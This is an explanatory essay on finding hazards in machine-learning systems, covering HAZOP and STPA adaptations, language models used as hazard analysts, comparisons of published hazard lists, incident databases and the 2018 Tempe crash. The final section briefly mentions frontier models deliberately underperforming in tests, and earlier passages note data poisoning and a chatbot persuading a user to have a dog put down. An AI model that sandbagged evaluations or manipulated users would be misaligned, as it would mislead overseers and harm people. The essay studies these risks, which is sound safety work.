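Zeller and Schnitzer mostly use the more modest phrase "sufficiently mitigated", which fits the evidence better. The technical safety report that EN 50129 requires has no suitable section for weaknesses that remain, so the project added a "Section 2½" between the second and third. It covers dangerous malfunctions that testers have found but developers cannot remove, often because retraining the network would cause new problems elsewhere.

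## Finding hazards that are on no list

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues tell teams to add their own concerns to the published list, but teams can't discover those concerns by reading the list. Safety engineers have procedures for this, and researchers have adapted two of them to machine learning. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design part by part and asks how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the commands and decisions that could cause them.

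### HAZOP with guide words for data and models

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of experts divides a plant into nodes, such as the pipe that feeds a reactor, and notes the attributes of each, such as flow. It then combines each attribute with a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "less", "more", "early" and "late". For "less flow", the team asks what could reduce the flow, what would follow, and what would prevent it. Most combinations reveal no hazard, but the team has to consider each one, including those nobody would have raised unprompted.

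*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. A neural network locates objects in the camera images, and planning software uses the result to choose a path. An ordinary HAZOP of the vehicle can record "misclassification" as a cause of trouble, but it has no node for training the network, so the team cannot ask why the network misclassifies. Qi and colleagues therefore analysed the vehicle on three levels.

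| Level | Sample nodes | Sample deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | No action, because no camera data arrive | Erratic trajectory |
| Development | Data collection, labelling, model deployment | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy |
| Inner model | Feature extraction, object detection | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs |

On the third level, each layer of a small network is a node. For networks with more than five layers, the analysts group the layers into blocks.

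Some guide words needed new meanings. "Less", which can mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data in AI development. "Part of" now refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added words, including "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label. Applying "incapable" to the labelling node can add a hazard to Schnitzer and colleagues' list, whose 24 entries include wrong labels but not images too murky to label. A team that does this has to decide what annotators should do with those images.

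### From a wrong label to an erratic trajectory

Applying the guide word "wrong" to the labelling node gives the deviation "wrong label". Qi and colleagues list human error as a cause and low prediction accuracy as the latent hazard. They call it latent because it can do damage only through the rest of the vehicle. They recommend checking the labels and setting a minimum accuracy for critical objects.

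Suppose annotators have labeled several rock ledges as docks. The network then misclassifies a ledge as a dock, and the planning software steers the vehicle towards it. At the system level, this is an erratic trajectory, meaning that the vehicle moves into an unsafe area. One system-level remedy is to keep a maximum safe distance when uncertain, but this would probably not help here, because a network trained on the wrong labels may classify the ledge as a dock with high confidence.

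Qi and colleagues propose two ways to connect the levels. The simpler is to look for matching guide words. "No localisation" in development and "no action" on the system level share the word "no", so the team should ask whether one causes the other. Qi and colleagues admit that this works only if the analysts happen to choose the same words. It would mislead the team about the mislabelled ledges, because the published entries for an erratic trajectory use "no" and "part of", while "wrong" appears on the system level only next to loss of communication.

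The other way is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Qi and colleagues drew only a fragment, which covers security threats on the two lower levels and has made-up probabilities. It does not reach from labelling to the trajectory, but invented figures can show what a complete version would do:

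- The labels contain a systematic error with probability 0.1.
- The network's accuracy is low with probability 0.6 if they do, and 0.1 if they do not.
- A docking attempt goes astray with probability 0.2 if accuracy is low, and 0.02 otherwise.

The probability of low accuracy is then

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15,

and the probability of an erratic trajectory is

0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.047.

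Label checks that cut the first figure from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the result to about 0.039. An acoustic guidance system that halved the 0.2 would lower it to 0.032, so on these figures the acoustic system is the better choice. Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to judge how likely an explanation is. After one erratic docking, the probability that the labels are at fault rises from 10% to 27%.

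The probabilities are hard to obtain because experts would have to supply them for every arrow. Qi and colleagues call the practical use of such networks an open challenge. Until somebody solves it, the three-level HAZOP can be used to find causes and trace them upward, but not to rank them.

### Working back from losses with STPA

A HAZOP starts from deviations, so it can miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA with such accidents in mind. It treats safety as a problem of control, and the controller may be a computer, a person or an organisation. The analysis has four steps:

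1. Analysts list the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, then the system hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint. If the hazard is that an aircraft leaves the runway, the constraint is that it must stay on it.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. They examine each command for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
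4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

The third step has its own version of guide words. A language model wrote the examples below, which concern an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes, for *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

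| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No brake command during an emergency landing |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | A brake command during the take-off roll |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A late brake command after the crew has abandoned a take-off |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The brake command ends too early during landing |

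In the fourth step, an analyst might ask why the brake command came late. A sensor may have failed, but the braking software may also have still assumed that the aircraft was taking off, or the crew may have wrongly thought they had armed the automatic brakes. Nothing is broken in the last two cases. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) takes the same approach to people, and says analysts should look for late or unclear information, mistaken beliefs about what the system is doing, and errors in written procedures.

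Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain. STPA seems better at covering the links between people and machines. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of hazard analyses for automated ships. In the studies evaluated, STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between the ship and its control centre on shore. Neurohr and colleagues want to store the hazards of such centres in a database, so that later projects can start with a list of hazards that earlier teams found by analysis.

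### Why STPA can begin before a model exists

A team can name the losses and system hazards once it knows what the system is for and who it could harm. The control structure requires a plan of the system, but the learned component can be a single box labelled "pedestrian detector", with its inputs and outputs. The team can then ask what happens if the detector reports a person too late, even before anyone has collected an image. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommends starting early because the results can still shape the design, and says a team can begin with the worst losses and extend the analysis later.

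After analysts identify which outputs would be dangerous, they can use the lists of root causes to find what might produce them. For example, if a detector reports a person too late, the possible causes among the 24 AI hazards range from missing hardware requirements to unrepresentative data.

Mylius also describes a pilot at Google that used STPA to study the reliability of a service. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The modest effort required is encouraging, but the engineers analysed an existing service and judged in hindsight what an early analysis would have achieved.

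### 1,159 hazards for a trail assistant

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails because they wanted to show that the method is worthwhile even for software that looks harmless. The chatbot consists of a general language model, written instructions and a connection to a trail database, with almost no safeguards of its own. They used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for much of the listing.

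Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help name 20 stakeholders, including trail managers and local businesses as well as hikers and developers. From what each stakeholder values, they derived 145 possible losses. They then looked for conditions that could cause each loss and found 1,159 hazards. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then helped merge similar hazards, while a person decided how broad the merged ones should be, which left 50 hazards.

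Hong and colleagues pursued three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, no central monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. The model generated 10 to 15 countermeasures for each. The team used these to design a new control structure with user feedback and a monitoring dashboard, then analysed that structure in turn.

The second round was the most productive. One command in the new structure was the data scientists' decision to change the language model or its instructions. According to the analysis, they might trust a new version too readily, or react too late because they had more data than they could handle. Relying on the dashboard also turned out to be naive, since nothing ensured that anyone looked at it or kept looking after many false alarms. A list of root causes in the data and the model is unlikely to have revealed this problem. Hong and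 colleagues added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

The stakeholder list contains GPT-4o's guesses about what a local business values, but nobody asked a local business, and a better prompt will not fix that. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms in the public sector, proposes that indirect stakeholders take part in the analysis, because they are committed to the public interest and know things that designers and operators do not.

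### Whether so many entries help

STPA generates many items to review, even for a small system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with five components and 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each command, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each unsafe control action. A language model can easily write all of these down, but reading them still takes a person a long time. At two minutes each, a person would need almost 39 hours to consider the trail assistant's 1,159 hazards. The 50 merged hazards would take less than two hours, but 10 to 15 countermeasures for each would add 500 to 750 items.

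Some of the 1,159 hazards add little. For example, the system's lack of support for customisation is listed as a hazard leading to the loss "lack of personalization", which is nearly the same thing. Another hazard, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing remedy. Under Leveson's rules, a hazard should be a state of the system that people want to prevent. "Nobody notices that the assistant is giving bad advice" would meet that rule and allow remedies other than a dashboard.

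Merging hazards can also hide differences between them. Each of the 50 final hazards combines 23 original ones on average. In one, the system recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This groups trampled plants with hikers who might die in a storm, although the two need different data and safeguards. Hong and colleagues did not include this hazard among the three they pursued, which they meant as illustrations. They published no ranking by severity, so a reader cannot tell that the storm hazard matters more than the personalisation hazard.

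Hong and colleagues concede that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. A long list probably buries the important entries if a team reads it from top to bottom. Because STPA links every hazard to a loss, a team could instead rank the 145 losses first, put deaths and injuries at the top, and trace only those downward before looking at anything else. The long list would still be useful as a record to search when something unexpected happens. But people who know the consequences have to do the ranking, and they have to do it before the merging.

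### STPA for a drone that learns by trial and error

With reinforcement learning, a single neural network, called the agent, may turn sensor readings directly into movements, so the analyst has no separate commands to examine in the third step. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the mission into phases and tests the trained agent in each one under disturbances.

They applied this to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The losses ranged from the death of a person to a failed delivery, and one of the hazards was coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. After 20 million training steps, they tested how well the drone could fly around a single tree.

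| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most of the failures to one unsafe control action, in which the drone turned away from the obstacle by the wrong amount. They added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the retraining results for a later paper.

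They conclude that the original drone is safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second around obstacles like those in training. Their own findings contradict this, because even with one tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which is the hazard they had set out to prevent. They also flew only 20 times in that condition, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The success rate does not reflect the near misses, which they could identify because they had drawn up a list of hazards at the start.

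With this version of STPA, the team can define losses, hazards and constraints before training, but it needs a finished agent to find the unsafe control actions. It might get some of the benefit before training by asking which disturbances the drone will meet. Wind is an obvious one in a forest, and the training could have included more of it from the beginning.

In work on the most capable general-purpose models, Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent inside an AI company. The analysis found human, organisational and technical causes that the sketch had not made explicit.

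### Language models as hazard analysts

Early trials left much of the analysis to the language model. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of an automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable without human intervention, but thought it might outperform human experts with careful design. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone and found weaknesses in both.

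Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported a much better result. They gave GPT-4o the control diagram of the aircraft brakes, along with losses and hazards from the STPA handbook, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Unnamed annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

The second figure is too high. The handbook's hazards cover several systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about hazards that did not belong to the aircraft. One describes a communication error that keeps a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 correct and useful, although the paper defines an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment. Without those 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios, or 54%, count as correct and useful. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026)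 reports a similar earlier result, in which about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified needed correction by an expert. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also point out that the handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

In a more convincing test, they gave the model 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss from the handbook and asked which belong together. The model found every link in the handbook and some that the handbook had missed. For example, the handbook does not link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury to a bystander. The model also proposed links that the handbook leaves out for less obvious reasons, so a person has to check its suggestions, but that takes far less time than looking for gaps by hand.

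In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models fill in HAZOP worksheets from the same plant diagram. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense, and the proposed safeguards were mostly procedures for people to follow. Superficial similarity can therefore be misleading, and a manager who does not read the entries may think a worksheet is finished because it uses the right vocabulary.

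The length of a machine-made list is also a poor guide to its quality. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran STPA with models from five vendors and obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Such lists are hard to compare. When their software matched entries by identifier, it reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controller.

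Tetteh and colleagues also addressed two weaknesses of these tools. A model may skip combinations, so their program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The tool can also introduce hazards of its own. When they applied STPA to it, they found that it might cite a standard that does not exist, or that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. Their program now logs every request to the model and blocks the finished report while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason.

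### Comparisons with engineers' own analyses

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with certified car-safety engineers. Its 3,000 cases come from workshops where engineers carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262. All concern a car that produces drive force when it should not. Each model was given a description of the driving situation and had to identify what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the severity, exposure and controllability that determine the integrity level. Another language model scored the written answers, and its scores agreed well with those of human engineers on a sample of 180.

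The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but they scored only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 at describing how the situation leads to the hazardous event. They often left out details such as a slippery road or a bend. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road that hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model wrote of a straight road and gave no distance. The summary of that case does not list a hill among the information the model received, so some of the low score may reflect what the engineers knew and the model did not.

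The models did worse on the ratings. The score for the integrity level averages performance over all levels, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. A perfect score is 1. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261. A short program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one serious error more common. They rated 41.0% of safety-relevant cases as needing no special safety measures, up from 14.9%.

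These results are better evidence about rating hazards than about finding them, because every case already named the malfunction and the resulting hazard for the vehicle. Newer models may also do better. For now, a language model looks more useful for suggesting hazards than for deciding which of them matter, even though long lists make that decision urgent.

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a three-phase tool that keeps engineers in charge. First, the engineer writes a short description of the system, and the tool derives requirements from it, which the engineer corrects. The tool then proposes hazards in a fixed format, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. Finally, the tool suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability. A SafeTRANS summary with the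 same title reports a trial on a limited manufacturing case. The tool produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took experts less effort than traditional workshops, but its list was less complete than one that experts had made alone.

### When engineers should see the machine's list

The order of work may help explain the missing hazards in the Fraunhofer trial. Siddique argues that a machine-made list narrows what engineers look for, because they adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard not on it. He estimates that engineers reviewing such a list spend 60% to 70% of their effort on verification. Managers who have seen a first draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the rest. He has not tested the theory on safety engineers, but he cites a field experiment in which 758 consultants used AI and their performance fell by 19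 percentage points on tasks beyond its ability.

In Siddique's model, these effects multiply. Suppose that engineers working alone find 70% of the hazards, a language model finds 40%, and their misses are independent. If they work separately and combine their lists, they miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, and find 82%. Now suppose that the engineers see the language model's list first, and that three of the effects each reduce the share they find themselves by a fifth. They then find only 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 36%, themselves. The combined list contains 1 − 0.64 × 0.6, or about 62%, which is less than the 70% they would have found alone. These figures are invented, and with smaller effects the language model would still help, but in this example it helps only if the engineers do their own search before seeing its list.

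Siddique therefore prefers that the engineers and the model work separately, or that the engineers finish a first analysis and then ask the model to find gaps. The second arrangement takes little effort to adopt. A team could do its own HAZOP or STPA on the worst losses, then use the model to go through the remaining combinations.

Accuracy alone is a poor reason to choose one model over another. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues, using laboratory safety as its example, that even a weak system can help if it finds hazards that people miss. Suppose there are 100 hazards and the engineers find 70. A model that finds 60 of the same 70 adds nothing. One that finds only 20, including 15 that the engineers missed, raises the total to 85. A team can tell which kind of model it has only by comparing two separate lists, so the engineers have to write theirs before they see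 the model's.

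## How complete the lists are and whether early analysis works

The case for hazard lists assumes that the lists cover most of what goes wrong and that a team that looks for these problems early will find them. Nobody has directly tested either assumption. The indirect evidence comes from incident reports, interviews with practitioners, one closely investigated accident, and comparisons of the lists with one another.

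### Ten causes in three lists

The table shows whether each of ten causes appears in the list of 24 AI hazards, in Bosch's 14 driving concerns, and in the 40 risk sources drawn from the EU AI Act.

| Cause | 24 AI hazards | 14 driving concerns | 40 AI Act sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Incorrect data labels | Insufficient labelling quality | Inaccurate data labels |
| Data that miss conditions of use | Insufficient data representation | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Insufficiently representative data |
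| Output that changes with small changes to the input | Lack of robustness | Brittleness | Lack of robustness |
| Test data used in development | Inappropriate data splitting | Leakage in the development cycle | No entry |
| Drift | Data drift, concept drift | Distributional shift over time | No entry |
| Unreliable confidence values | Uncertainty concerns | Uncertainty quantification challenges | No entry |
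| Performance measures that ignore danger | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | No entry |
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning | No entry | Data poisoning |
| Automation bias | No entry | No entry | Automation bias |
| Feedback loops | No entry | No entry | Self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops |

Each cause appears in at least one list, but no list has all ten. The counts (eight, seven and six) depend on the choice of causes, so they are not scores. For example, adding "nobody can stop the system" would have favoured the AI Act list, which has an entry for it.

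Many of the gaps exist because Abrecht and colleagues limited their list to perception tasks without feedback loops. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. If a company retrains its CV-screening program on the people the program helped it hire, an early preference for one university can grow with each retraining. A pedestrian detector trained once on labelled images does not have this problem.

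The AI Act list has no entry for drift, which is harder to excuse because data drift can affect almost any system in long use. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements behind their list do not explicitly address distribution shift or emergent behaviour. They say the same of explainability, although their list includes "AI output lacks interpretability". Deciding whether an entry counts as a match evidently takes judgement, which is also a weakness of the table above.

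Overlap between lists can sometimes show how much is still missing. Suppose two analysts separately examine a detector. One finds 20 causes, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. If their searches were independent and every cause was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method fails for the published lists because their compilers read one another's work. The 24-entry list cites Bosch's 2020 list for eight of its entries, so part of the overlap comes from borrowing, which makes the estimated total too low. If one list were a copy of the other, the two would overlap completely and the method would estimate that no hazards were missing.

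*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It collects published classifications of AI risk and sorts their entries into seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, which are divided into 24 subdomains. In the 2025 version, the average document covered eight subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. A team that relies on one published list is therefore likely to miss whole subjects, though some of these, such as effects on employment, lie outside the purpose of an engineering checklist.

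The repository's growth is more encouraging. The first version held 777 risks from 43 documents, in 23 subdomains, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in 24 subdomains. The number of risks more than doubled while only one subdomain was added, so the list of broad subjects may be nearly complete. However, the compilers put new entries into existing categories where they could, and a category as broad as "lack of capability or robustness" can cover almost any new way for a detector to fail.

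### What 499 incidents add

Lists compiled from the literature contain the hazards researchers have thought of. Incident reports offer a partly independent check on those lists. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) draws on 499 incidents from two public databases. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, what the harm was, and every technical or human failure that contributed.

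| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or false statements presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | A use the developer had not anticipated (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

The figures add up to more than 499 because an incident could have several failures. About 60% of the incidents involved a failure in use, and 40% involved malicious use, mainly deepfakes for impersonation, political deception, pornography or fraud. Neither the 24-entry list nor the driving list has an entry for malicious use of a system that works well. The AI Act list has a single entry for malicious use, "unwanted misuse", although it is the largest category here.

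This gap matters less for the components the older lists were written for. Only nine of the recorded harms were physical, so the study provides little evidence about train sensors or brakes. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most victims were using the system themselves. In the generative-AI incidents, most victims were other people, such as the subject of a deepfake.

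Developers may still have been able to help prevent incidents attributed to "use". The researchers looked for the failures closest to the harm, which favours causes that come late in the sequence of events. When lawyers submitted invented court cases to a judge, the study recorded both hallucination and the lawyers' failure to check. In the cases of fake pornography where the tool was known, it was built on an openly released model, so someone had decided to release that model well before the malicious use. The preprint by Li and colleagues described most incidents as "caused by" problems in use. The published version changed this to "associated with", which is the strongest claim such data can support.

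Incident reports are good evidence that a harm can happen. Li and colleagues found one harm missing from the classifications they started with, the flooding of places meant for human work with machine-made content. For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages because machine-written stories had overwhelmed the editors. A team can use such cases to find gaps in its own hazard list.

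The databases cannot show how often AI systems cause harm, because they do not record how often people used each system without harm. Reporting is also uneven, since deepfakes attract more press than badly cleaned data and companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up over years. When it was unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed that harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

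Incident reports also leave out problems that were prevented. Suppose careful teams catch nine in ten dangerous labelling errors before release. The databases can contain only the one they missed, so labelling errors will look rare, and a list that helped prevent the other nine will look unnecessary.

### When a risk occurs and when its cause arises

Slattery and colleagues classified 13% of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 version of the MIT repository as occurring before deployment and 62% as occurring after. The remaining 25% had no clearly stated time. In the first version, the figures were 10% before deployment and 65% after. The 2026 paper keeps the three categories but widens the third to include risks that span both periods.

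The repository records when a risk occurs, but its cause may be much older, so early analysis may help with more than the roughly one-eighth of AI risks listed as occurring before deployment. If annotators overlook half-hidden pedestrians and a car hits one two years later, the collision occurs after deployment although the mistake was made during data preparation. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the timing filter to separate cases where developers train a model on toxic content from those where the finished model shows toxic content to users, but the first can lead to the second.

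The percentages also count entries in documents, so a risk that ten authors discuss can count ten times. They measure how often people write about a risk, which may differ greatly from how often it occurs.

Reported incidents are split even more unevenly across the same categories. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only 2% of them as occurring before deployment. This is unsurprising, because a system usually has to be in use before it can harm anyone outside the company.

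To measure the value of early analysis, researchers would need to know when the cause of each problem arose and when somebody noticed it. A well-kept hazard log records when it was noticed and often allows a good guess at when it arose. A collection of logs from finished projects, including failed ones, would therefore be more useful for this purpose than additional incident reports.

### What practitioners report

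The best available evidence on late discovery comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), for which Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa, and the United States. All worked in fields where errors have serious consequences, such as health and wildlife conservation. They looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes a series of worsening effects later on.

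Cascades had a prevalence of 92%, or about 49 of the 53 people. Sambasivan and colleagues describe them as hard to see and slow to appear, but often avoidable. They blame cascades on ordinary working habits that treat data quality as unimportant.

This supports the idea that many causes enter early and are discovered late, but it is weaker evidence that an early search would have found them. The practitioners already knew how their projects had turned out, and the study had no comparison group of projects in which someone had checked the data thoroughly at the start. Interviews about problems also leave out the flaws that never mattered. A team that looks early has to deal with those flaws too, without knowing which ones will matter.

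In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022, presented at a conference in 2023), Rismani and colleagues asked 30 industry practitioners how they managed social and ethical risks, then collected their first reactions to STPA and to FMEA, the part-by-part method that Khlaaf criticises. They concluded that both methods could give risk work a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the machine-learning industry. Because the study collected only first reactions to the methods, it does not show how many hazards the practitioners would have found with them.

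Abrecht and colleagues cite another interview study, by Martelaro and colleagues, in which engineers wanted better tools, closer collaboration and a clearer understanding of what machine learning can't do. By 2025, little had changed in practice. Hong and colleagues write that developers seldom look for hazards before they cause trouble, and that the usual methods take too much time and need expertise most software teams lack. They add that most studies outside traditional safety-critical fields only discuss how hazard analysis might be applied.

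So evidence is scarce partly because these methods are not used much. Lists are easier to use, because reading 24 entries takes minutes and a full STPA can take weeks. But an entry such as "lack of data understanding" helps only if somebody then spends time studying the data.

### The Tempe crash

An investigated accident allows a more specific test. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report in 2019.

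The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response so that the car would not react to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

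A rough calculation shows how much the lost time mattered. At about 70 km/h, the car covered 19.4 metres per second, so Herzberg was some 109 metres away when the sensors first detected her and 23 metres away when the software recognised the danger. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

19.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

The car could have stopped easily at first. At 23 metres it could no longer stop in time, but immediate full braking would have cut its speed to roughly 25 km/h.

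The table sets the investigators' findings against the three lists.

| Finding | Closest entry | Stage at which a team could have raised it |
|---|---|---|
| The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Inadequate specification of the ODD | Scoping |
| The classification kept changing | Brittleness; lack of robustness | Modelling |
| The software discarded earlier positions | None | Design of the tracking software |
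| Uber delayed the emergency response and disabled the Volvo's braking | Inappropriate degree of automation, but only loosely | Scoping |
| The operator was not watching the road | Automation bias; inappropriate human oversight set-up | Scoping |
| Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and supervised operators poorly | Inappropriate human oversight set-up, in part | Scoping, and again when the crew changed |
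| Uber's safety culture was inadequate | None | No technical stage |
| Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient | None | Outside the company |

The entry on changing classifications is a close match. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a network may detect an object only now and then over a short video, which causes difficulties for the tracking software that receives its output. A team that took this entry seriously would have had reason to ask what the tracker did when a label changed. But the decision to discard the positions was ordinary software design, and none of the lists covers it.

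The lists are weakest on the causes that the investigators emphasized most. The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages, and they traced all three to the company's safety culture. Only the AI Act's list deals directly with people who supervise a machine, and none of the three lists covers a company's failure to make someone responsible for acting on the list.

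The one-second delay also shows that finding a hazard may not be enough. Uber's engineers knew about false alarms and dealt with them, but in doing so they slowed the response to real ones. The trade-off analysis that Schnitzer and colleagues require might have helped more here than any single entry on a hazard list.

Hindsight makes all these matches look better than they are. All three lists appeared after the crash, so Uber could not have used them. A reader who knows that Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk can easily see that the operating conditions were badly specified. Even if a team had had the same list entry in 2017, it would have had to pick out that omission from hundreds of possible ones, including fallen branches and people in wheelchairs. A match also proves little when the entry is as broad as "inadequate specification of the ODD", which fits nearly any accident in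 which something unexpected was on the road.

A fairer test would use analysts who had never heard of the crash. They would get a description of the car and its crew as they were in 2017, work through a list, and write down specific concerns. A judge could then count how many analysts mentioned pedestrians away from crosswalks, and how many of their other concerns never materialized.

### The missing trial

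No published controlled trial appears to compare teams with and without an AI hazard list. The interviews behind the 24-entry list and the expert feedback behind the driving list show only that engineers find the entries sensible, not that the lists help teams find more hazards.

Such a trial would not have to be large. Researchers could give every team the same small project with ten planted causes, such as mislabelled images and a test set that shares videos with the training set. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get a list. Suppose that teams without one find five of the ten causes on average, that a useful list would raise this to seven, and that results vary between teams with a standard deviation of two. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

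2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 2² ≈ 16 teams.

The list should leave out some of the planted causes. If teams with a list found more of the listed causes but fewer of the others than teams without one, the list would be narrowing their search, which Siddique fears machine-made lists do. The researchers should also record the hours each team spent, because if a list helps only by making people search for longer, extra meeting time could replace it. Showing that early discovery saves money or prevents harm would take a separate study that followed real projects for years.

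### Frontier AI

Tests with planted causes can show only whether teams find kinds of trouble that are already known. This is a severe limit for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Ziosi and colleagues describe five open problems in identifying the risks of these systems.

Many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with weapons, and on tendencies such as deliberately underperforming in tests. They pay less systematic attention to who gets access, what tools the model is connected to, and how people use it. Ziosi and colleagues consider this gap mainly a failure to apply what is already known, and the 301 incidents with failures in use are some evidence that it matters. They regard complex interactions as a problem for the methods themselves. For example, working backwards from a bad outcome to its causes suits uncertain situations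 but works poorly for a race between developers, in which each reacts to the others.

The third problem is identifying events that have never happened. Incident databases don't contain them, and a long classification that nobody has checked against experience can seem complete when it isn't.

Fourth, many safeguards for these models are new and have no long record of use, so an analyst who writes one into a risk register can't say how often it will fail. Fifth, and most limiting for early work, developers often assess a model before other companies have built products on it, while many of the harms arise only in those products. An early analysis therefore needs repeating whenever someone connects the model to something new, and that person may be the only one able to repeat it.
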